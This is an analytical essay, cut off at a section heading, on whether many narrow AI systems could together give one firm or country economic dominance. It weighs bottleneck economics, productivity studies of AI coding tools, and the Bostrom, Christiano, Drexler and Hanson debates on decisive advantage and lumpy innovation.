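# Could Many Narrow AI Systems Together Give One Actor Economic Dominance?

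## The argument and its terms

Automation means giving machines or software work that people used to do. Most of it happens one task at a time. For example, one program sorts a warehouse's orders and another reads invoices. The argument is that one firm, country or bloc of countries could gain decisive economic power from this ordinary kind of automation by owning enough simple artificial intelligence (AI) systems, each good for a single job. None of these systems would be a strategic technology on its own, in the way a nuclear weapon is.

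An imaginary manufacturer owns several hundred such systems. One plans its lorry routes. Others forecast demand, match payments to invoices, answer customers' questions about returns, propose a cheaper shape for a bracket, or adjust a furnace's temperature. A competitor could buy or build something close to any one of them, and no government would treat the invoice system as a military secret. But together they make the manufacturer's costs a little lower in every department. It can undercut its rivals and spend the profit on entering another trade, where many of the same systems are useful again. Could this continue until one owner holds most of the world's economy?

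### Terms

A *narrow AI system* does one task or a small family of tasks, such as routing deliveries or reading invoices, and cannot take on unrelated work. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial intelligence, international competition and the balance of power*, compared AI with electricity and the internal combustion engine rather than with a missile or a tank, because AI has so many uses. The narrow systems Horowitz had in mind performed "deliberately constrained tasks", such as playing the television quiz *Jeopardy*. A *general-purpose model* is one AI model that people can use for many different tasks and as the basis for many separate applications. The leading systems of 2026 are general-purpose, so hundreds of seemingly separate tools may run on a single model.

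*Economic dominance* means that one actor controls more than half of world output. The actor may be a firm, a country, or a bloc of countries acting together. Output means value added, which is the value of a producer's sales minus what it paid other producers for inputs. A retailer with very large sales can therefore account for a fairly small share of world output. *AI might let a few people control everything* (Hadshar, 2025) notes that no country currently earns more than a quarter of world output and no company earns as much as 1%.

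One reason for drawing the line at half comes from a simple model in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), in which larger economies grow faster than smaller ones. In that model, an actor with more than half of world output can pull away from all the others combined, but one with less than half falls behind if everyone else trades as one bloc. The model assumes that machines can do all cognitive and physical work, which is a far stronger assumption than the existence of many narrow systems.

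*Decisive strategic advantage* is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term, from his book *Superintelligence* (2014), for a lead, technological or other, large enough for its holder to "achieve complete world domination" (as quoted by Forethought). How large a lead is needed depends on the holder's surroundings. The EA Forum's reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. The entry also distinguishes domination from the power to destroy, since a dominant actor may have to be safe from every existing and future attack.

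### Three strengths of the claim

In its mildest version, the claim that many small systems could make one actor dominant means that the actor would lead many industries at once. A firm could rank first in twenty industries and still produce well under 1% of world output, because most industries are small relative to the world economy.

Economic dominance is a much larger claim, because it requires a share of world output at least twice that of any country today. The largest claim is that the actor could impose its will on everyone else, which is what Bostrom's term describes. A country that produced 60% of the world's goods might still be unable to coerce a rival with nuclear weapons. An actor with less than half of world output might also be able to coerce others if it controlled the right armed forces or a few inputs that nobody could do without. Evidence that automation helps big firms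 win markets supports the mildest claim directly, but it supports the other two only through several further steps.

### The argument in five steps

1. The automations add up. Hundreds of separate savings must sum to a large gain in output, and must not run into a bottleneck task, one that nobody has yet automated and that limits what all the other automation can achieve.
2. One actor controls them. The systems, or the income from them, must belong to a single firm, country or bloc, and not to the thousands of firms that use them.
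3. Its lead lasts. Rivals must fail to catch up by copying, whether through imitation, purchase, leaks or theft, for long enough that the lead pays off.
4. The lead compounds. The extra income must buy further growth, faster than growth elsewhere, until the actor controls more than half of world output.
5. Economic share becomes power. The actor must be able to turn its output into control over others who have armies, laws and the option of combining against it.

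All five steps must hold for somebody to be able to dominate the world. The first four are enough for economic dominance, and an actor might come to lead many industries on the first three alone. Even good odds at each step shrink quickly when multiplied. If each step had a 70% chance, given that the earlier ones had succeeded, all five would have about a 17% chance of holding. The 70% is only an illustration, but the chances do need to be conditional, because success at early steps makes later ones more likely. For example, an actor that has kept its lead for a decade has probably also built up the income that the fourth step needs.

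### Where the question comes from

Early writing on AI and power was about a single machine. Before Bostrom's book came out, Katja Grace and Luke Muehlhauser proposed in *Project guide* that researchers list the concrete ways an AI able to outperform humans "in any cognitive economic role" might gain influence over world affairs. Such an AI would be far more general than a narrow system such as an invoice reader.

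In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom also asked whether a single AI project would get to dictate the future, and his answer depended on the gap between the leading project and the next. If capabilities rise faster and faster once machines approach human level (he called this the takeoff), a project that starts slightly ahead may be vastly ahead by the time it reaches superintelligence. Whoever holds that lead could form what he called a singleton, a single decision-making agency for the whole world, strong enough to solve every major coordination problem. In this account the gap comes from a leap by one project rather than from the gradual accumulation of ordinary tools.

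Katja Grace led an online reading group on the book in the autumn of 2014. Her notes on the chapter about decisive strategic advantage, *Superintelligence 7* (Grace 2014), include a point directly relevant to the second of the five steps. She observed that all the copies of an AI program might together be far more capable than the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, because different parties across society might control them. She called this the usual outcome for technological developments. The many-systems argument relies on the same distinction between capability and ownership, but applies it in the other direction. If power depends on who controls the total capability, many modest systems under one owner might confer more power than a few brilliant ones that everybody has.

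The research group AI Impacts took up the wider question at a workshop on 26 January 2015 about "multipolar" futures, meaning futures with many AI actors instead of one. Its *List of multipolar research projects* records what the participants thought worth studying, and several entries could serve as research questions for the five steps. Participants asked how much a lead in a subsystem produces a lead overall, and how likely a large company such as Google, with its existing infrastructure, is to be the front-runner in a random new area it enters. They also wanted data on lumpiness, the economist Robin Hanson's word for how far gains come in a few large pieces rather than many small ones, and asked whether a team that was years ahead would keep extreme influence afterwards. One scenario they proposed for detailed study is a world in which anybody can buy maximally efficient software for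 any purpose and everything else stays as it is. That world has all the automation the argument calls for, but no dominant owner unless something other than the software sets one buyer apart from the rest.

The remark closest to the many-systems claim came in 2018 from Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who then directed the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford. In an interview published by Wiblin and Harris (2018) as *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, he imagined that progress in algorithms and chips had stopped and that people merely collected more data, built more sensors and added more computers. Even then, he thought, AI might be a "natural global oligopoly", an industry in which the incumbent in each service is very hard to dislodge. He named Facebook, Google and Amazon as companies that already held that position in their core business. In their summary, Wiblin and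 Harris refer to a "more oligopolistic global market structure".

Dafoe called this plausible and listed it as one of several risks from "narrow AI as we see it today". The argument does not fully support the claim that one actor could gain economic dominance. An oligopoly is a market with a few sellers, each of whom limits the others, and secure incumbents in separate services can have different owners. Dafoe also expected governments to react by building up their own AI champions behind trade barriers, as they had done with oil companies, cars and commercial aircraft. That would make the world economy less open and make it harder for any one champion to take over all of it.

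More recent writing puts the worry in terms of labour. According to *Extreme power concentration*, a guide to the problem by 80,000 Hours for people choosing careers, unprecedented automation could lower the value of human work and give small groups large AI workforces. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) describes a "turbocharged economy", in which AI systems drive growth across many sectors before anyone builds a machine with general human-level ability. In that period, some people become extremely rich while many others lose their jobs. This scenario is closer to the manufacturer with its hundreds of tools than Bostrom's single project is, but its AI systems carry out increasingly ambitious tasks and are not strictly narrow.

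### The size of the task

The best-known number in the debate is Paul Christiano's estimate that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano, an AI researcher, gave the estimate in a guest section of Grace's 2014 notes and considered such a jump conceivable but unlikely. He argued that new technologies usually spread because a small group with a technical lead still does further research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. He added that the group normally earns most by selling or leasing its technology, which is more useful the more widely people deploy it.

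A commenter in the group, diegocaleiro, thought the requirement was too strong. He argued that a project would not need more than half of the world's economic output, because controlling a well-chosen fraction, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, might be enough. He said the project could also steal wealth faster than the world economy created it. Christiano replied that even a 10,000-fold increase would leave the team with "a modest fraction of total output", and that after a 1,000-fold increase it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. He also said that theft works only for someone who is better at it than everybody else. He expected it to be more common for others to seize an economically dominant firm's assets by force.

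Current figures support his arithmetic. A billion dollars multiplied by 10,000 is $10 trillion. The International Monetary Fund's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) projects world output of $126.3 trillion in 2026 at market exchange rates, so the team would produce the equivalent of about 8% of it. The share would have been nearly 14% of the 2008–17 average of $73.8 trillion. The team would need a gain of about 126,000-fold to equal everyone else's output in 2026. These figures generously assume that each dollar of budget yields a dollar of output at the start, and that prices do not fall when one producer floods its markets.

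How much an actor's output must grow depends heavily on its starting share of world output. If that share is *s* and everyone else's output stays constant, the actor's output must grow by a factor of more than (1 − *s*)/*s* for it to control the majority. For a company with 1% of world output, more than any company has, the factor is 99. For a country with 25%, roughly the United States' share, it is 3. The many-systems argument therefore fits a large country or bloc much better than a firm. No collection of invoice readers and route planners will multiply a small team's output 126,000 times, but the argument does not require the actor to be a small team. A threefold gain while the rest of the world gains nothing is still far outside ordinary experience, and if the others grow too, the leader's growth factor must be more than three times theirs.

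Christiano described one way a small actor could become dominant despite this arithmetic. If the value of some resource changed drastically, for example because AI research suddenly came to matter more than everything else, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might find itself with 90%. He thought this was not too likely, and dangerous only if the change was fast and unexpected. Without rapid changes, he saw little reason to expect AI to spread differently from other technologies. Narrow systems that firms install one department at a time are among the slowest and most visible forms of automation, so by his reasoning they are unlikely to produce a dominant actor unless something other than surprise keeps rivals from adopting them too.

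## How separate automations add up to a large gain in output

A firm's gain from AI depends more on the share of its costs that the systems affect than on how many systems it owns. A manufacturer with thirty tools that affect half of its costs may be able to undercut every rival, while one with three hundred tools that together affect 2% of its costs will gain little. To work out the total gain, economists treat production as a collection of tasks and ask what each task costs and how much the other tasks depend on it.

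*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives a standard version of this view. Either people or machines can do each task, and a firm uses whichever is cheaper. The tasks stay the same while the methods change. Farmers have always tilled the soil, but they once did it by hand, later with an ox and a plough, and now with a tractor that uses satellite navigation.

In this model, replacing workers with machines saves almost nothing at first, because a firm normally switches when the machine has just become as cheap as the worker. The gain comes later, because machines improve faster than people do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that in American business since 1950, the productivity of machines at their tasks has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than that of workers at theirs. The manufacturer's invoice reader may therefore barely pay for itself in its first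 year and save money mostly through later versions.

### Small gains add up

The economist Charles Hulten published the basic rule for adding such gains in 1978. According to Hulten's theorem, the proportional gain in total productivity is, to a first approximation, the sum of the gains at the separate tasks, each weighted by that task's share of total costs:

total gain ≈ s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + … + sₙgₙ

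Here *s* is a task's share of costs and *g* is the proportional gain in productivity at that task. For small changes, a 1% gain in productivity is the same as a 1% fall in cost. The theorem assumes competitive markets and is exact only for very small gains.

Suppose a firm uses fifty AI systems, each of which cuts the cost of a different task by 20%, and each task makes up 1% of the firm's costs. Each system saves 0.2% of the total, so the fifty together save 10%. The same budget then buys about 11% more output, or nearly 12% if the firm can easily do more of the tasks that have become cheaper. A single system that cut the cost of half the firm's work by 20% would have the same effect.

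This supports the first step of the many-systems argument, at a modest scale. A firm whose costs are 10% below its rivals' can do very well in a trade with thin margins. But a hundred such systems, covering every task the firm performs, would raise its output per unit of cost by only 25%. That is far short of the threefold gain that even the United States would need for economic dominance.

### Why large gains do not simply add

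Larger gains require much deeper savings, and Hulten's theorem is less reliable for savings that large. *AI Economics* (2026) gives the example of a lawyer who drafts documents twice as fast but still has to meet clients, wait for reviews and appear in court. The value of the faster drafting depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is 0, the firm needs its tasks in fixed proportions, as a car needs one engine and four wheels. If σ is 1 or more, enough of one task can make up for a shortage of another. If σ is between 0 and 1, every task is essential and the scarce ones limit total output.

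Suppose that tasks with a combined cost share *s* fall to a fraction *p* of their old cost. In the standard model, the cost of a unit of output falls to

[(1 − s) + s·p^(1−σ)]^(1/(1−σ))

of what it was. If the automated tasks become free, *p* is zero and unit cost falls to (1 − s)^(1/(1−σ)). With σ = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so making half of all costs free cuts unit cost to a quarter and raises output 4-fold.

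In an economy with a hundred tasks, each making up 1% of costs, making fifty of them free raises output 4-fold if σ = 0.5. Making ninety free raises it 100-fold, and making ninety-nine free raises it 10,000-fold, the multiple Christiano thought a billion-dollar team would need. Automating the last nine therefore multiplies output by 100, as much as automating the first ninety. If nobody can automate those nine tasks, a country with ninety excellent systems has 1% of the output it could have had with ninety-nine.

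These figures rest on a generous assumption, which is that the workers and machines freed by automation move to the remaining tasks and do them just as well as those already there. Jones and Tonetti assume instead that the inputs to the remaining tasks stay fixed, which changes the exponent from 1/(1−σ) to σ/(1−σ). The difference is large:

| Cost share that becomes free | σ = 0.5, freed inputs move | σ = 0.5, other inputs fixed | σ = 0.3, freed inputs move | σ = 0.3, other inputs fixed |
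|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.04-fold | 1.02-fold | 1.03-fold | 1.01-fold |
| 50% | 4-fold | 2-fold | 2.7-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 90% | 100-fold | 10-fold | 27-fold | 2.7-fold |
| 99% | 10,000-fold | 100-fold | 720-fold | 7.2-fold |

Fixed inputs are probably the better assumption for the first years, since accountants who lose their jobs can't quickly become electricians. Over decades, people retrain and investment goes elsewhere, so the actual gain should move towards the larger figures.

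But few systems make a task free, because they need chips, electricity and usually somebody to check their work. If the automated tasks make up half of costs and become ten times cheaper rather than free, output at σ = 0.5 rises about 2.3-fold instead of 4-fold, even when freed inputs move to the remaining tasks. If tasks making up 99% of costs become ten times cheaper, the gain is 9.6-fold, and doing the same for the last 1% would raise it only to 10-fold. The last few bottleneck tasks therefore become decisive for whether many narrow systems transform an economy only after the other tasks are nearly free. Until then, how far costs fall at the tasks already automated matters at least as much.

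Bottlenecks also make automations worth more together than apart. Making the tasks in either half of costs ten times cheaper gives a 2.3-fold gain. Two independent gains of that size would multiply to about 5.3-fold, but making both halves ten times cheaper gives a 10-fold gain, because neither half limits the other any longer. This is the best economic case for the many-systems route, since it favours an actor who automates broadly over one with a single brilliant tool. The economist Ben Jones came to a similar conclusion about research and development. As Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, summarise his work, broad coverage of tasks matters more than superhuman ability at a few of them.

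### How tight the bottlenecks are

Most estimates of σ are well below 1. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, based on studies of how easily firms substitute machines for labour as a whole. The average estimate in a survey of the literature is 0.3, and estimates in recent papers range from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper limits on σ because the studies also count the gains from automating new tasks.

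Their second piece of evidence is the share of value added that American businesses pay for the use of computers. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously. This is consistent with σ below 1, where an input takes a smaller share of spending as it gets cheaper. In the example where half of costs become ten times cheaper, the automated half shrinks to 24% of the new total. This makes it harder to become dominant by owning automated systems. Unless the owner can charge far more than the systems cost to run, most of the income goes to whoever does the tasks that are still expensive.

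The estimated gains from AI can look surprisingly small. Software accounts for about 2% of American output, and Jones and Tonetti calculate that infinite productivity in all software tasks would raise output by about 2% at σ = 0.5. They also calculate that infinite productivity in cognitive work that accounts for a third of output would raise output by 18% at σ = 0.3. At the same elasticity, the gain would be about 78% if the people who used to do that work could all move to other tasks without loss.

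Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that a desktop computer today has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive, because people still have to decide what to compute. He concludes that large gains will come only when the vast majority of weak links, his term for bottleneck tasks, are gone. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports one of Jones's illustrative calculations, in which AI replaces half of all economic inputs and total output rises by 19%. That figure is consistent with a σ of 0.2 and the other inputs held fixed, which implies tighter bottlenecks than most of the estimates suggest.

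This line of work goes back to a 2019 model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, who treated AI as a further round of automation. In their model, people and machines have constant productivity at each task, and the share of automated tasks rises at a pace that is assumed rather than explained. In Jones and Tonetti's summary of the model, bottlenecks may hold growth down for a long time, but growth could become explosive if AI completely took over the production of both goods and ideas.

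In Jones and Tonetti's model, the pace of automation depends on new ideas. They consider what happens if some tasks always need people, such as calming a confused elderly patient with dementia at night or rewiring a renovated building. If such tasks make up 5% of the total and machines become infinitely good at the other 95%, output rises by a factor of 20^(σ/(1−σ)), or about 3.6 at σ = 0.3. After that, the economy grows only as fast as people improve at the remaining tasks.

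There is some historical evidence that separate automations add up, though slowly. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, they would have lost at least 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023. That is a loss of about one percentage point a year, so 73 years of task-by-task automation roughly doubled productivity. The estimate is fragile because they measured how many tasks firms had automated by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call "heroic". The estimate also falls from 87% to 57% if σ is set to 0.1.

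Some forecasters doubt that the remaining bottlenecks will last. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the disagreement between economists and AI optimists largely to the weight that economists give to weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts far faster growth by 2040 than even Jones's fastest scenario, because its author thinks automation will come sooner. That disagreement is mostly about timing, since someone who expects machines to do 99% of all work by 2040 can accept the bottleneck formula and still predict an enormous gain.

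### Estimates for the whole economy

*The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which the economist Daron Acemoglu released in 2024 and *Economic Policy* published in 2025, contains the best-known estimate of AI's effect on productivity. Acemoglu used Hulten's theorem, multiplying the fraction of tasks that AI would affect by the average saving on those tasks. He put the fraction at 4.6% within ten years, according to *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025). *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives his result as about 0.06% of extra productivity growth a year. That adds up to roughly 0.6% over a decade, which implies an average saving of about 13% on the affected tasks. MIT Sloan reported the corresponding rise in total output as closer to 1%.

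The estimate is now mainly of historical interest. Acemoglu based it on studies available in 2024, before agents that write whole programs were widely used. The estimate also holds only if AI works through savings and productivity gains at individual tasks, so it leaves out any value from completely new products.

Other economists have put different numbers into the same formula. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, reassessed the evidence on how many tasks AI affects and how much it saves. Jones and Tonetti report that this gave 0.7 percentage points a year, more than ten times Acemoglu's estimate. Aghion and Bunel also compared AI with earlier technological revolutions and got 0.8 to 1.3 points. Francesco Filippucci, Peter Gal and Matthias Schief of the OECD started from Acemoglu's approach and got 0.3 to 0.9 points, according to the abstract reposted in himaginary's *奇跡か伝説か* (2025).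 The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) added a timetable for adoption, based on how comparable technologies had spread.

Haskel and Corrado cite published forecasts for labour productivity that run from 0.12 to 3.5 percentage points a year. The formula helps explain this wide range because it multiplies two uncertain numbers, so an economist who triples both gets nine times the result.

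A more recent estimate by the same pair uses a different method, projecting from how much firms have been investing in software, data and other intangible assets. The central estimate is up to 1 point a year in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe, according to MS2Discovery's *Distinguished visiting speaker AI as an innovation*, the announcement of a talk by Jonathan Haskel.

A gain of 1 point a year adds about 10% to output over a decade, and even 3.5 points a year adds only about 41%. For economic dominance, the difference in gains between actors matters more than either figure. If the United States gained 1 point a year from AI and Europe 0.3, American output would grow by about 7% relative to European output in ten years. None of these forecasts is based on machines taking over nearly all work, so they cannot rule out the far larger gains at the bottom of the table above.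 But they do suggest that the automation economists can currently measure falls far short of producing gains that large.

### From faster tasks to finished products

Software offers the best evidence of what happens to a large gain at one task, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records of each stage of their work. A programmer writes lines of code, bundles related changes into a *commit*, and submits a group of commits for review as a *pull request*. The team then packages the project as a *release* that others can install.

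In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for shared code. They combined the site's public records with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tools. By 2025 many apparent non-users were probably using AI privately, so they compared each adopter with a developer in the same calendar week one year earlier who had shown similar activity over the previous twelve weeks.

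The effect on commits grew with each generation of tools. Tools that complete a line as the programmer types raised commits by about 40%. Adding agents that edit code under the programmer's supervision brought the gain to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. The gains were much smaller at later stages of software production. With all three kinds of tool, developers produced about 17 times as many lines of code and 2.8 times as many commits, but worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and made 1.3 times as many releases.

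Demirer and colleagues then looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new applications had generally grown, but total use of new applications in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. MIT Sloan likewise reported no corresponding increase in downloads or user reviews. The researchers could not tell whether the extra applications were poor or users had not found them yet.

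The pattern fits a σ of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. At that value, if the earlier stage carries half the weight in the later one, an unlimited supply of code would raise the later stage's output by only 26%. The model also implies that a tool raises final output more when it is used closer to the finished product, because fewer human stages follow it. A modest system for approving releases might therefore add more than an excellent one for writing code. An actor with hundreds of narrow systems would need to choose them by their place in the chain as well as their performance.

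Demirer and colleagues did not randomly assign the tools, and their data omit the software that companies write for internal use, where much of the value may lie. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies one company that writes such software. In June 2025, its chief technology officer gave the engineers a year to double the number of pull requests they completed per person. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. It compares the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months.

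The company reached its target in the tenth month. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, or 2.09 times the starting level. The researchers' main estimate of AI's own contribution is smaller, at 46%. Two stricter statistical methods gave gains of only about 14% and 18%, and the 18% gain was not statistically significant. Only about 12% came when a developer first used the tools, and the rest built up with use. The gain was about 44% in repositories created since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, which was too small to distinguish from chance.

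Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company responded by automating much of the checking. The share of pull requests that received an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share of changes that engineers later had to undo did not rise, but this is a coarse test of quality that does little to detect hidden defects or code that will be hard to maintain. The researchers consider the company an unusually favourable setting and think its results are closer to an upper limit than to an industry average. They also measured pull requests, and more of them need not mean more value for customers.

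### Complementary inventions and slow adoption

The company's ten months are short by historical standards. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who describe AI as a "normal technology", argue in *AGI is not a milestone* that its economic effects will take decades. Before electricity, computing and the internet raised output much, people had to make many complementary inventions, design useful products, train workers, reorganise firms, and settle the laws and customs for their use. AI may have general abilities, they say, but people have to make it useful one field at a time, and long-run growth will depend on the sector that improves least.

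The manufacturer's route planner, for example, needs accurate delivery addresses, and its demand forecasts are of little use if the purchasing department still orders stock once a quarter. Each tool needs its own connections and its own overseer who knows when to distrust it. The number of possible connections also grows faster than the number of tools. Three hundred tools have almost 45,000 possible pairings, and although most will never matter, someone has to find out which ones do.

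AI could also do the integrating. If an agent could read the manuals, connect the systems, test the results and redesign the work around them, most of the delay that Narayanan and Kapoor describe would go away. The software company's experience offers some support for this, since it moved a large part of its code review from people to machines in less than two years. Other bottlenecks that seem to require people permanently may also be automated.

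Narayanan and Kapoor are "extremely skeptical" of such drop-in replacements for workers because they expect that firms will have to carefully evaluate each system and fit it to its setting. Some remaining obstacles are not technical. Whether an AI system can replace a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people. Agrawal and colleagues, summarizing Ben Jones's work, list physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption as limits that would remain even with unlimited machine intelligence.

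The reply also changes the argument it is meant to defend. An agent that could both install an invoice reader and redesign a furnace control would not be a narrow system. If quick integration depends on such agents, the decisive technology is a general-purpose model, and the many narrow systems are only ways its owner uses it.

With narrow systems alone, integration remains slow, but it may be faster for some actors than for others. Narayanan and Kapoor think the United States' real advantage over China is its greater use of digital records and cloud computing and its better-trained workforce, since Chinese models are at most a year behind. So two countries could buy the same three hundred systems and gain very different amounts.

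## Whether one actor would control the many systems

Suppose the world economy consists of a hundred markets of equal size, and one actor has a 30% chance of leading each of them. If the outcomes are independent, the actor will probably lead about thirty markets, and its chance of leading more than half is about 1 in 100,000. If a single shared cause decides every market, the actor leads either all of them or none, and its chance of leading more than half is 30%. The odds in each market are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how strongly the outcomes are correlated.

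The shared cause also has to be strong. Suppose the actor has a 30% chance of gaining some general advantage, such as a much better workforce, while its overall chance of leading each market stays at 30%. If the advantage gives it a 60% chance of leading each market, it has about a 29% chance of leading more than half of them. That figure falls to 14% if the advantage gives it a 50% chance in each market, and to 0.5% if it gives it a 40% chance. So the advantage has to make the actor the likely leader in a typical market. Even then, a market leader may have only a fifth of the sales.

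### What could link the markets

Economies of scope are the savings from having one firm do several things instead of leaving them to separate firms. For example, a firm that runs both a warehouse and a delivery service may need only one database of addresses. But such savings don't always require a single owner, since separate firms can often buy or rent the same resource. A resource links one actor's success across many markets only if that actor's rivals can't get it on similar terms.

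Data gives one actor a fairly good reason to control many systems. In the technical report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler gives the example of self-driving cars. If a thousand cars send their records to one developer, they collect a given amount of driving experience in a thousandth of the time one car would need, and the training cost per car is a thousandth as much. The developer can also correct a rare error once for the whole fleet. Owners tend to keep their data because it is hard to sell: a buyer can't judge it without seeing it, and may not need to pay after seeing it. But Drexler's argument applies to machines that do similar tasks, and driving records won't help a system read invoices. Customer records carry over better from one industry to another, although *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) points out that privacy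 law can stop a company from pooling them.

Computing power is more flexible, because the same chips can plan routes and check invoices. That flexibility also makes chips easy to rent out, and an owner who rents them to competitors helps the competitors too. Owning chips gives a firm an advantage across markets only when chips are so scarce that the firm would rather keep them, or when a task needs more chips than most firms can afford. A typical narrow system needs neither scarce chips nor a large number of them.

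An actor with enough capital can buy the leading firm in each market instead of competing with it. Private-equity investors already do something similar on a small scale when they buy one company in a trade and then add its smaller competitors. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that these add-on deals rose from 43% of American buyouts in 2002 to almost 72% in 2020, in services from optometrists to car washes. A buyer could install the same booking and pricing software in every firm it acquired. However, many investors compete for such firms, and a seller who knows how much the software will add to profits can ask for a price that includes most of that gain.

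Engineers who have connected one company's invoice reader to its accounts will probably do the next job faster. Since integration is the slow part of automation, an experienced team might keep its advantage when it moves to a new trade. But employees can leave for a consultancy that sells their skills to the whole industry, and much of what they learned about a bakery's orders will be useless at a steelworks.

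Established ways of reaching customers can make up for a mediocre product. A firm that sells accounting software to a million shops could quickly offer them an inventory-forecasting tool, perhaps at a discount for buying both, and outsell a slightly better tool from an unknown supplier. But this advantage is limited to its existing customers, so it wouldn't help the firm sell products that shops don't buy, such as furnace controls. Competition authorities can also forbid some forms of bundling.

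A shared general-purpose model is the link that reaches the most systems. When its developer improves it, the invoice reader, the route planner and the program that redesigns brackets may all get better on the same day. But if the developer sells access to everyone, competitors' tools built on it get better too.

### Many services or one large system?

In 2019, the main debate about the structure of future AI was whether it would consist of many services or a few integrated systems. Drexler expected many services, which would translate languages, design machines, test software and eventually develop new AI services, until together they could do anything a generally intelligent machine could do. He called this "comprehensive AI services". No single service would need every ability, so developers could build, test and reuse them separately. They could also set one system to check another.

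Drexler was writing about safety, and he mainly argued against the idea that advanced AI would be one self-improving agent. He made no firm prediction about ownership. He noted that independent groups were then doing AI research and thought that automated research could stay decentralised. But he expected automation to increase the advantages of proprietary tools and large corporate resources. If those tools improved steeply, he wrote, wide gaps might open between competing groups and leave one leader with the strongest capabilities.

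Drexler saw only a loose connection between how an organisation divides up tasks and how an industry divides up ownership. One company could own a thousand separate services, and many companies could each run a copy of the same integrated system. He also distinguished "supercapabilities", which are enormous by present standards, from Bostrom's "superpowers", which exceed the combined capabilities of everyone else, so a service that anyone can hire is only a supercapability.

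*How Lumpy AI Services?* (Hanson, 2019) compares the fear of a few all-powerful AI systems with Marx and Engels's prediction that capitalism would produce a monopolist in each industry, and that these monopolists would merge into a few giants running everything. This didn't happen, and Hanson thinks economists have a good explanation in the theory of when a firm should make something itself and when it should buy it.

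According to this make-or-buy theory, a firm does better to make what it must coordinate closely with its main decisions, especially if a contract with an outside supplier would be hard to write. Otherwise, buying tends to be more efficient. A manufacturer might therefore build its own furnace control, because it depends on a secret process, but buy its invoice reader from a company that sells the same product to all its competitors. Hanson says that, because of effects like these, most scholars don't expect unregulated firms to become huge. He also lists several policies that make technology firms larger, including regulations with fixed compliance costs and taxes on exchanges between firms but not within them.

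Hanson's argument about services concerns the lumpiness of tasks, meaning how many tasks a single system can do efficiently. He has also long argued that innovation isn't very lumpy. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, he said that most innovation consists of many small improvements and that most of the value in tools comes from fairly specific tools. His evidence included the performance of the best locomotives since about 1800, where the largest jumps make up a small part of the total improvement. He also said that citations are distributed among academic papers in a similar way in every field, with the most-cited papers receiving a fairly small share of the total.

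One actor is less likely to control most of the gains from AI if they come in many separate pieces. If all the value comes in one piece, an actor with a 30% chance of getting it has the same chance of controlling most of the value. If the value is split into five equal and independent pieces, and the actor has a 30% chance of getting each, its chance of getting more than half falls to 16%. With eleven pieces it is 8%, and with twenty-one it is under 3%. Hanson's data on past innovation therefore count heavily against one actor's dominance, if AI resembles past innovations such as locomotives. There is some reason to doubt his view of AI, since in the same interview he expected human-level AI to be at least a century away, which now looks far too long.

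Unlike Drexler, Rohin Shah, who writes on AI safety, thought a single general agent would be better than separate services at most tasks once somebody could build one. He expected services to come first because they need less computing power. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, his summary of Drexler's report, Shah pointed out that deep learning had repeatedly favoured end-to-end systems, in which one program learns the whole task from input to output, over systems that engineers assemble from separate parts. This had happened in computer vision and language processing and seemed to be happening in robotics.

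Peter McCluskey, whom Hanson quotes, was only mildly persuaded by Drexler. Drexler wanted people to divide a goal such as curing cancer into narrower ones and check each, which McCluskey thought might delay a cure by hours or by months compared with a unified agent. McCluskey also doubted that modular design matters as much in machine learning as in ordinary software. But he raised the possibility that people underrate decentralised AI, as they do markets, because such systems are hard to picture. Another critic in Hanson's article argued that if many services need similar abilities, merging them will probably be more efficient.

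If the critics are right, there will be fewer, larger systems, and so fewer contests to win. That makes a single winner more likely, but more than one firm might still be able to build such a system. Ten firms with equally good general agents would compete just as ten firms with equally good collections of services would.

### Knowledge at headquarters

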